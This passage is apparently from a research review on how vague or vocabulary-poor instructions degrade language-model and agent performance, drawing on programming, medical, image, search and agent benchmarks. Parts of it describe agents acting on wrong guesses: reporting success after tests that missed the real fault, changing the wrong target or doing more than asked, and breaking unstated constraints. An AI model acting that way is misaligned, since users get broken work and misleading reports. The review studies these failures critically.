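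To test the effect of words, Lucchetti and colleagues marked every reference to 12 programming concepts in 953 student prompts. They then replaced the terms for one concept at a time with others that students commonly used, such as "whole numbers" for "integers", and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. Some of the 65 replacements made a prompt more technically precise and others less. Two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 model, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, each wrote 200 programs for every original and altered prompt, and the researchers compared how often the programs passed all the tests.

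Most replacements made no reliable difference. Correcting a student's terminology produced no reliable gains, which is the strongest evidence here against the vocabulary explanation. Success rates rose reliably only for the larger model, and only when "argument" replaced other words for a program's input or when the everyday word "change" replaced other words for converting one type of data to another. Testing 65 replacements on two models meant 130 comparisons, so a few such results could easily be due to chance.

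Some word substitutions made prompts much less likely to work. For the larger Llama, replacing "return" with "print" had an estimated effect of −2.8 on the log-odds scale, which multiplies the odds of success by about 0.06 (e^−2.8). A prompt that would otherwise work half the time would then work about 6% of the time. Replacing "list" with "set" was also very harmful. The models seem to have taken these words in their technical sense. In programming, printing a value displays it, while returning it passes it back to the rest of the program, and a set is a different type of data from a list.

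So a beginner is safer using an everyday phrase than a technical term that means something else. The shop owner risks the same misunderstanding with "page jump", which sounds like a complaint but is also the name of a feature.

In the other half of the study, experienced programming teachers listed the facts needed to solve each of 33 problems, usually three to eight facts per problem. They then traced these facts through 303 sequences of prompts, each showing one student's attempts at one problem. A student's last prompt succeeded 86% of the time when it contained every fact on the list, and 40% of the time when at least one was missing.

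Students who got stuck were usually editing prompts that lacked facts without adding those facts. Some sequences of prompts were circular, meaning that a revised prompt led back to a failure the student had already seen. Only 30% of those sequences ended in success, compared with 72% of the others. Within the circles, 90% of the edits involved prompts with missing facts, and 75% only reworded what was already there or changed its level of detail. Of the 44 sequences that broke out of a circle, 13 did so when the student added a new fact, 20 when the student added detail to an old one, and only seven through a trivial edit.

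The evidence that missing facts make prompts fail is strong, but less direct than the evidence against vocabulary as the cause. Lucchetti and colleagues tested the effect of changing words in prompts, but not of adding missing facts to failed ones. Students who included every fact may also have understood the problem better or written more clearly. The teachers drew up their lists of facts partly by reading successful prompts, so it is less surprising that successful prompts contained those facts. The paper's introduction also overstates the result by describing prompts with missing facts as almost always failing, when 40% of them succeeded. In many of those cases, the student had copied in the expected answers, or the name of the program or its inputs had supplied the missing fact.

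Prompts that contained every necessary fact sometimes failed as well. One student asked for the total mass of all the planets in a table and wrote, "If the key is a planet", to mean that the program should check whether each entry was a planet. But "planets" was also the name of the table, so the model wrote code that checked whether each entry was in the table, which was always true. The prompt failed because one of its ordinary words had two meanings.

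The students had also finished a programming course, so they had at least some word for each concept. The replacements were words that students commonly used for basic ideas such as lists and loops. The experiment therefore shows little about someone who has never heard of a concept and can only describe its effects.

### What other users were missing

Medicine has more jargon than beginners' programming, but people can describe many illnesses without it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) chose ten common conditions for that reason. They gave 1,298 adults in the UK written accounts of a patient's symptoms, habits and medical history, and asked which health service the patient needed and which conditions might be responsible. Three groups consulted a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A fourth group used whatever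 they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

Given the full accounts, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The group without a model had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with people using the models. The groups did not differ reliably in their choice of health service.

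Part of the loss occurred in what people told the model. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of their conversations with participants, compared with 94.9% of cases when they had the full account. Bean and colleagues examined 30 of the conversations and found that in 16, the person's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the person mentioned further symptoms later. An even larger loss occurred after the model replied, because people often failed to pick out the right suggestion from its answers, which better wording in the first message would not have fixed.

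The participants had suitable words and could see the facts on the screen. They left out details because they lacked the medical knowledge to tell which ones mattered, not because they were careless. Bean and colleagues compare this with an ordinary consultation, where a doctor asks questions because patients may not know which symptoms are important.

Wording may have mattered in at least one pair of conversations. Two people sent very similar messages describing symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. But language models can also give different answers to identical messages, so one pair isn't enough to establish that the wording caused the different advice.

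Bean and colleagues repeated the experiment with another language model playing the patient. These simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, much more often than real people did. Their results also did not predict which medical problems real people would find difficult. A test with only simulated users would have missed much of the trouble real people had.

Liu and colleagues studied 24 people, most with at least some programming experience, who typed requests into a spreadsheet program. Codex, a code-writing model from OpenAI, turned each request into code that the participants could not see. To keep participants from copying the wording of the tasks, the researchers deliberately described each one in a long-winded way. This seems to have worked, because participants' first requests were mostly quite different from one another.

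One task was to find out how many times New Orleans had won the Super Bowl, the American football championship. Several participants asked almost exactly that. The table listed each game's winner in one column and its host city in another, and the model counted the games New Orleans had hosted. A person would have understood the request. The participants did not know that the model would not reliably connect "won" with the right column.

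Participants usually responded by adding information. Across 293 requests, they named the columns to use 104 times and spelled out the method of calculation 95 times. They also used code-like expressions in 62 cases. One participant typed "rows where basement not zero" to find houses with basements, and remarked that it would make little sense spoken aloud. Liu and colleagues report that such wording was effective, but the changes in style often came with new information. For example, "Select column winner where text includes new orleans" is more code-like than the original question, but it also names the column. The study therefore can't separate the effect of the style from that of the added information.

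Half of the participants could also see a plain, step-by-step restatement of what the code did, which they could edit and send back. In interviews, seven of these 12 said they picked up vocabulary or phrasing from it. One said it helped them learn "what it wants me to say", a phrase that became part of the paper's title. Taylor's library users had likewise recast their questions to suit what they expected of the system. Everyone in both groups eventually finished all three tasks. The restatements did not reliably reduce the number of attempts, but they did help people see when an answer was partly right and could be built on.

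With pictures, there may be too many facts to state. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, separated what a model can make from what people can get it to make. Suppose that V_best is how much a user would value the best possible image, V_model is the value of the best one that the model can produce, and V_user is the value of the one that the user actually gets. Then

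V_best − V_user = (V_best − V_model) + (V_model − V_user)

The first bracket is the model's shortfall in ability. The second is what is lost because the user cannot steer the model to its best result. Vafa and colleagues measured the second alone by having each model produce an image, then showing it to a person who had five attempts to reproduce it by describing it to the same model. The model had just made the image, so the first bracket was zero.

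Participants tried to get image models to reproduce target images by describing them. Across ten models and 554 targets, other people judged the results unsatisfactory 60% of the time. The participants could see the target throughout, so they had the facts about it but no practical way to put a whole picture into words. Choosing among suggested pictures later proved more effective than rewriting the description.

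The models also contributed to the problem. Judges compared each person's first description with both the target and the image the model had made from that description, and 54% of the time they thought the description fitted the target better. By the fifth attempt, this had risen to 62%. If the descriptions had simply been bad, they should rarely have fitted the target better than the model's image. The 54% is close to the 50% expected if the descriptions fitted both images equally well, which suggests that many of them left out whatever distinguished the two. The 62% is harder to explain that way. People were apparently describing the target reasonably well by then, but the models were still not producing it.

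A smaller experiment by the same group came closer to making people do without the right word. In it, 62 people saw a news headline and a rewritten version, and tried to get a language model to produce the rewritten one. They could use words from the original headline but not from the target. Raters were very satisfied with only 17% of the results, and the last attempt was closer to the target than the first only about half the time. The Bell group's students were far more successful at describing common objects without naming them, but their readers only had to identify a familiar thing. The model had to produce a particular sentence, and many other sentences would have fit the same description.

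### What an expert's term adds

Lucchetti and colleagues replaced words with near-synonyms to keep the information in each prompt roughly the same. That was the right way to isolate wording, but outside an experiment, experts' terms often carry extra information. If the shop owner says "layout shift" instead of "jumping", the agent can tell that it should check images, banners and fonts rather than links or scrolling. Swapping the terms would therefore change the instruction's content as well as its style.

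The owner can supply those facts without the term. "The text moves down when the picture appears" is plainer than "layout shift" and more informative, because it includes the cause. A technical term is useful to someone who knows what it covers, but an owner who only half understands "layout shift" might use it for a page that returns to the wrong scroll position. An agent that took the term literally, as Llama did with "print", would then waste time on images and fonts.

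Expert-sounding wording did not reliably help in the student experiment either. Replacing a phrase with "execute a for loop with" lowered both models' success rates, and even the standard terms "iterate through" and "loop through" lowered the larger model's success rate. The automatic replacements may have made some sentences awkward, so these results do not mean that programmers should avoid the terms. But they do not support the idea that a prompt works better merely because it sounds professional.

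All of these studies, even those published later, used models from before 2025, so their failure rates are out of date. Sensitivity to synonyms is a weakness of the model that better training can reduce. In the student experiment, 21 of the 65 replacements reliably lowered the success rate of the smaller Llama, compared with 15 for the larger one. The difference between these two models of the same generation is modest, but it is in the expected direction.

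Missing facts are a weakness of the request. A better model can guess more of them from context, such as the need to round a grocery bill to the nearest cent, but it can't recover a preference that nothing in the context reveals. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) start from this view in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*. They train an assistant by deleting details from complete descriptions of images and rewarding it for recovering them through questions. They argue that people both say too little and leave out the wrong things. But the simulated user can supply any deleted detail when asked, so the training covers only details that users leave out, not ones they lack the words for.

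## What does an agent do with a task it was only partly told?

When a language model misunderstands a question, the person gets a wrong answer they can at least read, but an agent that misunderstands an instruction goes on to change files, run programs and report that it has finished.

### From a gap to a wrong result

Suppose the lamp shop's pages jump because the browser restores an old scroll position when customers go back from a lamp's page to the list. The owner tells an agent to "stop the page jumping". The agent reads the shop's code and finds several photos with no width or height set. Missing dimensions often make pages move, so the agent assumes the owner meant that kind of jump.

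A sensible guess like this can still be wrong. Suppose images cause the problem in 50% of shops whose owners complain of jumping, banners in 20%, fonts in 15% and scrolling in 15%. An agent that always blamed images would be right more often than one that always blamed any other cause, but it would still be wrong for half the owners.

Acting on that guess, the agent adds dimensions to every photo and tests the page's Cumulative Layout Shift score, which improves because the photos did need fixing. The test doesn't cover the back button, so the agent sees no sign of a problem and reports success.

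The owner now has to check the result. Anyone can see whether a page stays still, but the owner has to think of going back from a lamp to the list, and a summary about aspect ratios doesn't mention that check. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) argues that automatic tests don't remove the need for checking, since users must then check whether the tests capture what they wanted. In a survey of 162 people, *From Prompting to Verification* (2026) found that professional developers, novices and non-developers had largely similar views of the quality of AI-written code, but differed more in what they could do about its problems. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) cites the case of a user who pasted 31 error messages in a row into the system and still couldn't debug the program.

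A wrong guess can also do new damage. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested coding agents on harmless but underspecified instructions for operating software systems. Across agents and models, some runs changed the wrong target or did more than the user intended. An agent that removed the lamp shop's anchor links would make this kind of mistake.

### Agents often miss the gap

An agent could avoid all this by noticing that the instruction fits several faults. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents notice this separately from whether they can ask good questions and use the replies. They started with 500 issues (reports of faults or requests for changes) from 12 open-source Python projects. Human reviewers had already judged these issues detailed enough to solve. The language model GPT-4o then shortened each one, keeping its specific terms but dropping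 much of the detail, especially code snippets and error messages.

The researchers randomly gave each agent either the original issue or the short version, and told it that it could ask questions. An ideal agent would ask only about the short versions, and an agent that could not tell the two versions apart would be right 50% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 did best, but it failed to ask about 44% of the short versions. When the prompt described questions as critical to success, that share fell to 18%, and the model asked needlessly about only 3% of the originals.

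Other models responded differently to the same encouragement. Llama 3.1 asked about nearly everything, including 93% of the complete issues. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, however the prompt was worded, although it was about as good as Sonnet 4 at fixing software. Skill at the task evidently does not guarantee that an agent will notice what is missing. The experiment counted only questions in the first three turns, so it may have missed agents that would have noticed the gap later.

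In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied deep research agents, which run many searches and write a long report with citations. They took research questions from three existing collections and had a language model remove limits such as time and place, replace technical terms with general words, or drop preferences about the answer. The most severe version of each question combined all the changes that applied to it. The agents' instructions included no warning that a question might be incomplete.

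The table shows how three agents responded to the most severe version. Each range covers the three collections.

| Agent | Asked the user | Stated an assumption | Showed no awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 0.2–1% | 13–51% | 48–87% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 13–18% | 8–33% | 55–74% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.5–2% | 6–18% | 80–93% |

Stating an assumption gives the user a chance to object, but this helps less if the user doesn't know the terms. "I assumed you meant layout shift" may sound reasonable to the lamp shop owner. In three of the four kinds of altered question, reports with a stated assumption lost more quality than reports that showed no awareness of the gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may recognise a gap mainly when it is wide, which is also when they are most likely to guess wrong, so the result does not show that stating assumptions does harm.

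A vague word may be harder to notice than a missing one. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared the two using Gemini 3 Flash. Vague phrases such as "the file" or "an appropriate color" often led the model to make confident but incorrect assumptions, whereas deleting the information completely could make the gap more obvious. A vague word like "jumping" gives the agent something to act on, so it has less reason to stop.

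### One guess leads to another

An early mistake can affect more of the work in a long task. An agent asked for a film director's birthplace might first have to identify the film from a description. If two films fit and the agent picks the wrong one, all its later searches will be about the wrong director.

*When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) introduces DiscoBench, a set of 211 such questions. Each question requires a chain of searches in which one result leads to the next. The researchers altered one to three links in each chain so that a description fitted several things, the version or standard of comparison was unclear, or a stated fact was wrong. This produced 463 ambiguities, and a simulated user had a clue for resolving each one.

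The best of 11 models, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, answered 43% of the ambiguous questions correctly when its instructions did not mention ambiguity. Five of the models also answered unambiguous questions, and scored 27 to 40 percentage points higher on them. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, scored 81% instead of 41%. Reminding models to watch for ambiguity made them much better at detecting it, but raised the average share of correct final answers only from 29% to 34%.

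Tao and colleagues then compared what nine models did at 146 of the ambiguous links. Agents that searched and then asked the user got past the link 93.4% of the time. Those that guessed straight away succeeded 56.5% of the time, and those that searched repeatedly before guessing succeeded 51.9% of the time. The agents chose these strategies themselves and may have searched more at harder links, so the figures do not prove that extra searching hurts, but it did not replace the information the user had.

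These rates show how quickly guesses add up. If an agent guesses at three links, and each guess independently has a 56.5% chance of success, the chance that all three are right is

0.565³ ≈ 0.18

If each of the three links has a 93.4% chance of holding, the chance that all three hold is 0.934³ ≈ 0.81. This is a rough illustration, because real links are unlikely to be independent.

Models generally detected factual errors more easily than descriptions that fitted several things. Tao and colleagues think this is because a factual error conflicts with the evidence that a search turns up, while a wrong candidate may fit everything the agent finds. The lamp shop's photos are one such candidate. Their missing dimensions are a real fault, so nothing in the code contradicts the agent's reading.

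The research agents also relied more on their own guesses when questions lacked detail. Their searches used fewer words from the user's question, and usually contained more words that appeared in neither the question nor the documents found so far. One question was about how temperature affects the nets that the fungus *Duddingtonia flagrans* uses as traps. With only "a fungus" in place of the name, DR Tulu wrote about other species that trap worms, and even about structures in the fruiting bodies of very different fungi. Its score against the original question fell from 0.75 to 0.25.

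### A finished task can still be wrong

In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured separately whether agents finished a task and whether they kept to the user's constraints. The researchers adapted 48 practical tasks, such as transcribing audio and setting permissions for a folder. Each task had a complete version and six others, in which the goal, the context or the constraints were ambiguous or missing. Context included which data to use, and constraints covered what the agent was allowed to do. In one task, the complete request was for an exact line count. When the goal was ambiguous, the request was for a suitable summary, and when the goal was missing, the request identified the file but not what to produce.

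The researchers ran five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, in four harnesses, which are the software that supplies a model with information and runs its tools. They tried every combination three times, for a total of 20,160 runs. They judged each run against the complete task, including any rules they had withheld from the agent.

| What the agent received | Finished the task | Kept to the constraints | Did both |
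|---|---|---|---|
| Complete task | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Ambiguous constraints | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Missing constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Agents usually didn't finish a task when its goal was unclear. Some had paused to ask a question and got no reply, so the low completion rates reflect sensible behaviour as well as bad guesses.

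By contrast, when constraints were missing, agents finished as often as they did with the complete task, but no run was acceptable. It would be unfair to blame an agent for breaking a rule it never received, but the user still gets a finished job that breaks it. The lamp shop owner, for example, had not thought to forbid dropping the typeface they paid for, so an agent could drop it to stop the text from shifting.

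A research report can also look sound while answering the wrong question. On one collection, DR Tulu's average score against the original questions fell from 0.79 to 0.29 when the questions lost every kind of detail they contained. On the other two collections, the share of its citations that supported its claims did not change reliably, so a reader who checked the references might not realise that the report had drifted from the subject.

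### How much could a reply recover?

Vijayvargiya and colleagues also measured how well agents performed when they asked questions. The agents rarely asked on their own, so the researchers required them to. Another copy of GPT-4o played the user and could see the complete issue. Claude Sonnet 4 then solved 89% as many issues as it did with the complete text, compared with 59% for Deepseek-v2 and 54% for Llama 3.1. All six models reliably solved more issues than they did without asking and fewer than they did with the complete text.

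An agent that asks a question also has to use the answer. Qwen 3 Coder sometimes asked which files it needed to change, received the answer and then searched the code for them anyway. It solved 52% of issues when it got the file locations and 55% when it didn't.

Pu and colleagues tested longer and more varied work, with 285 incomplete versions of office tasks, software repairs and tasks that required several online tools. To choose what to delete, a language model estimated how much each detail mattered and how easily an agent could guess it. Both scores were 0, 0.5 or 1, and the researchers combined them as

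priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

A vital detail that an agent could not guess would score 1, and one that it could easily guess would score 0. The researchers then ran agents on the incomplete tasks. They called a deletion "outcome-critical" if every attempt failed, "divergent" if the results varied and included some successes, and "benign" if agents reliably succeeded. They discarded cases where the deletion had created a different but clear task, such as "Find all users" when the original asked for users aged 18 to 34.

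On the tasks with online tools, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 47% of the incomplete versions in at least one of three attempts. When it could ask a simulated user questions, it solved 78%. On the software repairs, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 81% of its attempts and improved from 69% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in only 11% and did not improve, though it had started higher, at 79%.

The 47% does not show how often ordinary instructions fail, because the researchers chose the mix of tasks, and agents had failed every earlier attempt at half of the tasks with online tools. Allowing three attempts also makes the results better than an owner who tries once would see. The improvement from asking questions is more informative, because the tasks were the same with and without questions.

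Huang and colleagues only estimated the benefit of replies. Suppose that C is 1 if the agent asked for information during a run and 0 if it did not, and J is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed. F is the same agent's average success on the complete version of the task. The estimated success after a reply is

(1 − C) × J + C × F

Runs in which the agent asked no question keep their actual result, and runs in which it asked one get the result it usually achieved with complete information. Scoring runs this way raised average success by 6.6 points when goals were ambiguous and 24.1 points when they were missing, or about 15 points for goals overall. The gain was about 8 points for context and 3 for constraints. The larger gain for missing goals fits the LHAW finding that missing information can be easier to notice than vague wording.

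Even with the added 15 points, agents would succeed on only about 34% of tasks with unclear goals, compared with 76.5% of fully specified tasks. The main reason is that they seldom asked questions, doing so in roughly one in ten underspecified tasks in three of the harnesses and about one in four in the fourth. The estimate assumes that the user can supply everything missing and that the agent then works as well as if it had known from the start.

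### What deletion leaves out

All five experiments mainly remove or blur part of a clear instruction, so they measure the effects of omission and ambiguity more than those of a lack of vocabulary.

Ambig-SWE is an especially clear case because its short versions deliberately kept the specific terms. These versions resemble notes from a programmer in a hurry. The lamp shop owner could say when the page jumps but not whether scroll restoration is the cause, so an agent would learn nothing by asking for the cause. Deepseek-v2 often made a similar mistake by asking about technical details the user didn't know.

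The deep research study comes closest to testing a vocabulary gap, because one condition blurred only technical terms. On one collection, this reliably lowered all three agents' scores. DR Tulu averaged 0.57 on these questions, compared with 0.79 on the complete set. But replacing *Duddingtonia flagrans* with "a fungus" removes information as well as a name. Someone who didn't know the name might write "the fungus that catches worms in little nets", which is much more specific. Blurring the terms also didn't always lower scores. When a question about treating zeolite with sodium hydroxide mentioned only "a mineral adsorbent" and "a base", DR Tulu still covered the original materials, and its score rose from 0.59 to 0.84.

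Wen and colleagues based their changes on real conversations. Three junior researchers used DR Tulu for two weeks and rewrote their questions when the answers were unsatisfactory. In 176 cases, the final question contained information missing from the first, and in 37% of these the addition was a technical term or a specific name. The 37% covers only questions that needed rewriting, and the conversations do not show whether the researchers lacked the word or left it out.

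Telling a simulated user to behave like a beginner doesn't remove its knowledge of the task. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) prompts a language model to play a "clueless, casual NON-expert user" and always to leave something out. But the model also receives a summary of the task, so it could state the details it leaves out.

Some findings should still apply to people who lack the words. An agent's tendency to proceed despite missing details probably matters whether the user forgot those details or could not express them. The recovery figures are much less likely to apply, because they depend on a user who can answer the agent's questions. The size of the losses also depends on how much information the researchers removed.

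### Requests in people's own words

Real instructions are often sparse, but agents can make up for some of what they lack. In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) examined 718 opening requests that developers had typed to coding agents. In 88% of them, the developer described the problem or the feature they wanted and little or nothing else. Only 7% of the task descriptions in two standard tests of coding agents were that sparse. When the researchers cut and reworded 381 of those descriptions to match the real requests, the success rates of seven models fell by an average of 6.4 percentage points. The models did not include the strongest available at the time.

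Casual wording alone had no reliable effect, which agrees with the student experiment by Lucchetti and colleagues. For software faults, removing the statement of the program's intended behavior lowered success by about 8 points, while removing the steps that reproduced the fault made no measurable difference on average. The lamp shop owner could easily describe the intended behavior by writing "when people go back to the list, it should stay where they left it". Beginners often leave this out. *Understanding Student Perceptions, Mistakes, and Debugging Approaches when Solving Natural Language Programming* (2026) found that students' unsuccessful first prompts for one set of problems commonly failed to describe what the program should return.

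The developers in the RealSWE data presumably knew more terms than a shop owner would. Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su (2026), in *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency*, came closer to testing people who lack them. They showed 100 students sample applications and had them instruct an agent to build the same thing. The students never saw the code, but they could try the result and ask for changes. Some applications deliberately had no familiar purpose, so students had to describe them feature by feature instead of summing them up in a phrase.

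Students who knew more computer science got better results (a correlation of 0.39), as did students who wrote better (0.29). Squared, these correlations mean that each factor alone could account for about 15% and 8% of the variation in results, respectively. Computer science knowledge still predicted success after the researchers controlled for general reasoning ability. It might have helped by giving students the right words, showing them which details mattered or making them better at testing the result, but a correlation can't show which.

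Geng, Mulla and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Student-AI Interactions in Vibe Coding*, watched nine students from an introductory programming course and ten from an advanced one build a web application with an agent. The advanced students were much more likely to give the agent relevant details about the feature they wanted and the existing code. But even the beginners were not complete novices, since they were taking a programming course.

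*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a much larger medical study, randomly assigned 13,917 members of the general public to one of five agents that interviewed them about their symptoms and suggested possible diagnoses. Participants described their own symptoms in their own words. But the agents were meant to interview people, so the study provides little evidence about what happens when an agent acts on a vague instruction without asking.

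None of these studies compares instructions for the same task from people who know the technical term and people who have never heard it. Researchers could show both groups a recording of the fault on the lamp shop's page, give each person's instruction to the same agent, and have each person judge the agent's repair.

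## Can people repair a request by rephrasing it?

When an instruction fails, most people try again in different words. Search engines have recorded millions of such attempts. A changed version of a request, made after the first one failed, is called a reformulation, though search researchers use the term more broadly for any change to a search that pursues the same need. *Analyzing and Evaluating Query Reformulation Strategies in Web Search Logs* (Huang and Efthimiadis, 2009) cites an estimate that about 28% of web searches were reformulations in this broader sense.

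### What searchers change

*Patterns of Query Reformulation During Web Searching* (Jansen, Booth and Spink, 2009) analysed about 1.5 million queries typed into the search engine Dogpile on one day in 2005. A program compared each query with the same person's previous one and classed 558,292 as changes to an earlier query.

| Change from the previous query | Share of changes |
|---|---|
| Same length, some words replaced | 22.7% |
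| Accepted the search engine's suggestion | 22.2% |
| Words added | 16.3% |
| Same words, different content (such as images) | 11.8% |
| Longer, with some words replaced | 9.9% |
| Shorter, with some words replaced | 9.8% |
| Words dropped | 7.2% |

People lengthened their queries more often (26%) than they shortened them (17%), but many went back and forth. After people lengthened a query and replaced some of its words, their next change shortened it half the time. Jansen and his co-authors concluded that searchers often start out unsure how to express what they need.

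Sometimes the search engine supplied the missing word. One person looking for a music video typed "how come", then "how come eminem", and ten seconds later accepted the suggestion "how come d12". D12, Eminem's group, recorded the song.

The program treated any query that shared no word with the previous one as a new topic. If the lamp shop owner had replaced "page jumping" with "layout shift", the program would have recorded a new topic. This mistake seems to have been rare, since a manual check of 1,000 queries found only 13 errors caused by a switch to a related, narrower or equivalent term, such as from "snake" to "cobra". But a person checking the log would also miss a switch if they didn't know the two terms were connected.

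Huang and Efthimiadis studied which changes to a search query worked. They used about 36 million AOL search queries and sorted 3.4 million reformulations into 13 types, including added words, dropped words, related words and corrected spellings. They judged success mainly by whether people clicked on a result.

Adding words was among the most helpful changes whether or not the previous search had led to a click. Replacing a word with a related one helped mainly after a search that had. In that case, people clicked again three times as often as they didn't. After a search without a click, they were more likely to leave the new results unclicked too. Correcting the spelling, by contrast, worked best after a search without a click.

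Replacing a word with a similar one seems to refine a search that is already in the right area. It helps less if the search is in the wrong area, such as when a shop owner searches for "page jumping" and gets instructions for making anchor links.

Clicks are a rough measure of success, since people may click on a useless page or read the answer without clicking. Huang and Efthimiadis also compared the positions of the results people chose when they clicked after both queries. On average, the second chosen result was four places higher after a word substitution and about three places higher after an addition. But it was also nearly two places higher when the program classed the second query as new, so better wording probably explains only part of the improvement.

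The success figures also leave out many of the changes that matter most for a vocabulary gap. The researchers' program missed 39% of the reformulations in a sample they labelled by hand. They examined 200 of the missed reformulations and found that 108 (54%) were rephrasings too complex for the program's rules. That amounts to roughly a fifth of all reformulations (0.39 × 0.54 ≈ 0.21). In one example, a person changed "how to calculate nutritional values" to "weight watchers calculator", switching from describing the task to naming a tool for it, which is the step the shop owner finds difficult.

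### Where the new words come from

People who know a subject have an advantage here. White, Dumais and Teevan (2009), in *Characterizing the Influence of Domain Expertise on Web Search Behavior*, compared experts and non-experts searching in medicine, finance, law and computer science. The experts used different vocabulary, visited different sites and succeeded more often in their own field. However, the researchers inferred expertise from visits to certain specialist websites. Experts may also be better at recognising a good result, and we can't tell from search logs how much of their success came from that skill and how much from their choice of words.

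Non-experts can pick up words as they search. Eickhoff, Teevan and colleagues give an example from a popular search engine's logs in *Lessons from the Journey*. Someone first typed a symptom, "weak wireless signal", then searched for "how to expand wifi range" and clicked on a page from a shop that sells repeaters, which extend a network's reach. The next search, "wifi repeater how to", named a remedy.

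To find out how common this is, the researchers traced the words people added to their queries in February 2013. In searches for how to do something, 44% of the added words appeared on pages the person had just spent at least 30 seconds on, and 23% appeared in the short extracts on the results page, with some appearing in both. The other 49% appeared in neither, so people must have found those words elsewhere or known them already.

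*An Eye-Tracking Study of Query Reformulation* (Eickhoff, Dungs and Tran, 2015) recorded where ten students looked as they searched, mostly on biomedical topics they knew little about. Of the words the students added to their queries, 43% had appeared on earlier pages, but the students had looked at only 21% of the added words before using them. Counting every added word that appeared on an earlier page may therefore overstate the vocabulary people pick up by a factor of about two. The study was small, and the students may have already known some of the words they looked at.

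A search can teach people vocabulary even when it fails, because the results may contain terms they didn't know. An owner who searches for "text moves when pictures load" may see "layout shift" in the first few extracts and can try that term right away.

### Recognising a good result instead of naming it

Some search systems do the rephrasing themselves. In relevance feedback, the user marks some results as relevant, and the system adjusts the query to find more like them. Lewis and Sparck Jones (1996), in *Natural language processing for information retrieval*, give the example of a search for "a cheap method for prefabricated housing". If the user marks a document that mentions "unit construction", the system can add "unit" and "construct" to the query and find other documents that use this term for prefabrication, although the user never typed it.

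The classic way to make the adjustment is Rocchio's formula, which dates from the 1960s. It represents the query and each document as a list of numbers, one for each word:

q′ = α q + β × (average of the relevant documents) − γ × (average of the irrelevant documents)

Here q is the original query and q′ is the new one. The constants α, β and γ set how much weight to give the original query, the relevant documents and the irrelevant documents. Common choices are α = 1, β = 0.75 and γ = 0.15.

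Suppose that the only two words are "jump" and "shift", and that the shop owner searches for "jump". The query is then (1, 0). The owner marks two web pages as relevant. One uses "jump" once and "shift" three times, and the other uses "jump" once and "shift" five times, so their average is (1, 4). The owner marks a help page about anchor links as irrelevant. It uses "jump" five times and never uses "shift", which makes it (5, 0). The new weights are

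jump: 1 × 1 + 0.75 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 1

shift: 1 × 0 + 0.75 × 4 − 0.15 × 0 = 3

The new query is (1, 3). A simple system scores a page by multiplying each word's weight by the number of times the page uses it, then adding up the results. A useful page that says "shift" four times and never says "jump" scores 0 with the original query and 12 with the new one. The help page scores 5 with both, so the useful page moves ahead of it.

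Relevance feedback suits someone who can recognise the right answer but has no word for it, though at least one good result has to turn up first. If the owner could only mark the help page as irrelevant, the new query would be (0.25, 0), which gives "jump" less weight but adds no other word. Lewis and Sparck Jones likewise write that relevance feedback needs "a sensible starting point", and they observed that many users had little skill at modifying a request after it failed.

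### When the system guesses

Query expansion adds words to a search to find relevant documents that use different terms. The system can do this without asking the user anything. One common method, pseudo-relevance feedback, treats the top results of the first search as relevant and adds words from them to the query.

In the shop owner's case, the top result might be the help page about anchor links. Suppose it uses "jump" five times and "anchor" four times. With the same α and β, and no documents marked as irrelevant, the weight of "jump" rises to 1 + 0.75 × 5 = 4.75, and "anchor" enters the query with a weight of 0.75 × 4 = 3. The second search will favour pages about anchor links even more strongly than the first. A page that mentions only "shift" will still score 0.

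Researchers call this query drift. Pseudo-relevance feedback often improves results on average but makes many individual searches worse. It is most likely to help when the first results are already good, so an owner who starts with the wrong word may benefit least.

A system can limit the damage by expanding only the words that need it. For each word in a query, Zhao and Callan (2012) define the term mismatch probability as the proportion of relevant documents that do not contain the word:

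P(mismatch) = relevant documents without the word ÷ all relevant documents

If 100 web pages would help the shop owner, and 95 of them contain "page" but only 20 contain "jumping", the mismatch probability is 5% for "page" and 80% for "jumping". It would make sense to add alternatives for "jumping", such as "shifting" and "moving", and to leave "page" alone. A system does not normally know which documents are relevant before it runs the search, but Zhao and Callan report that it can estimate these probabilities reliably at that stage. They use the estimates to decide which words need alternatives.

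*Modeling and Solving Term Mismatch for Full-Text Retrieval*, Zhao's talk on the same research, described mismatch as very common. Dumais gives a sense of the effect of such problems, reporting that searches in controlled tests routinely missed 50% to 80% of the material known to be relevant. She points out that these omissions are much harder for people to notice than irrelevant results, which they can see.

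### When each attempt is a whole task

Rephrasing works in search partly because it is quick and a failed search changes nothing. In the AOL records, people who added or substituted words typically did so about a minute after the previous query. An agent, by contrast, may work for hours and alter files along the way.

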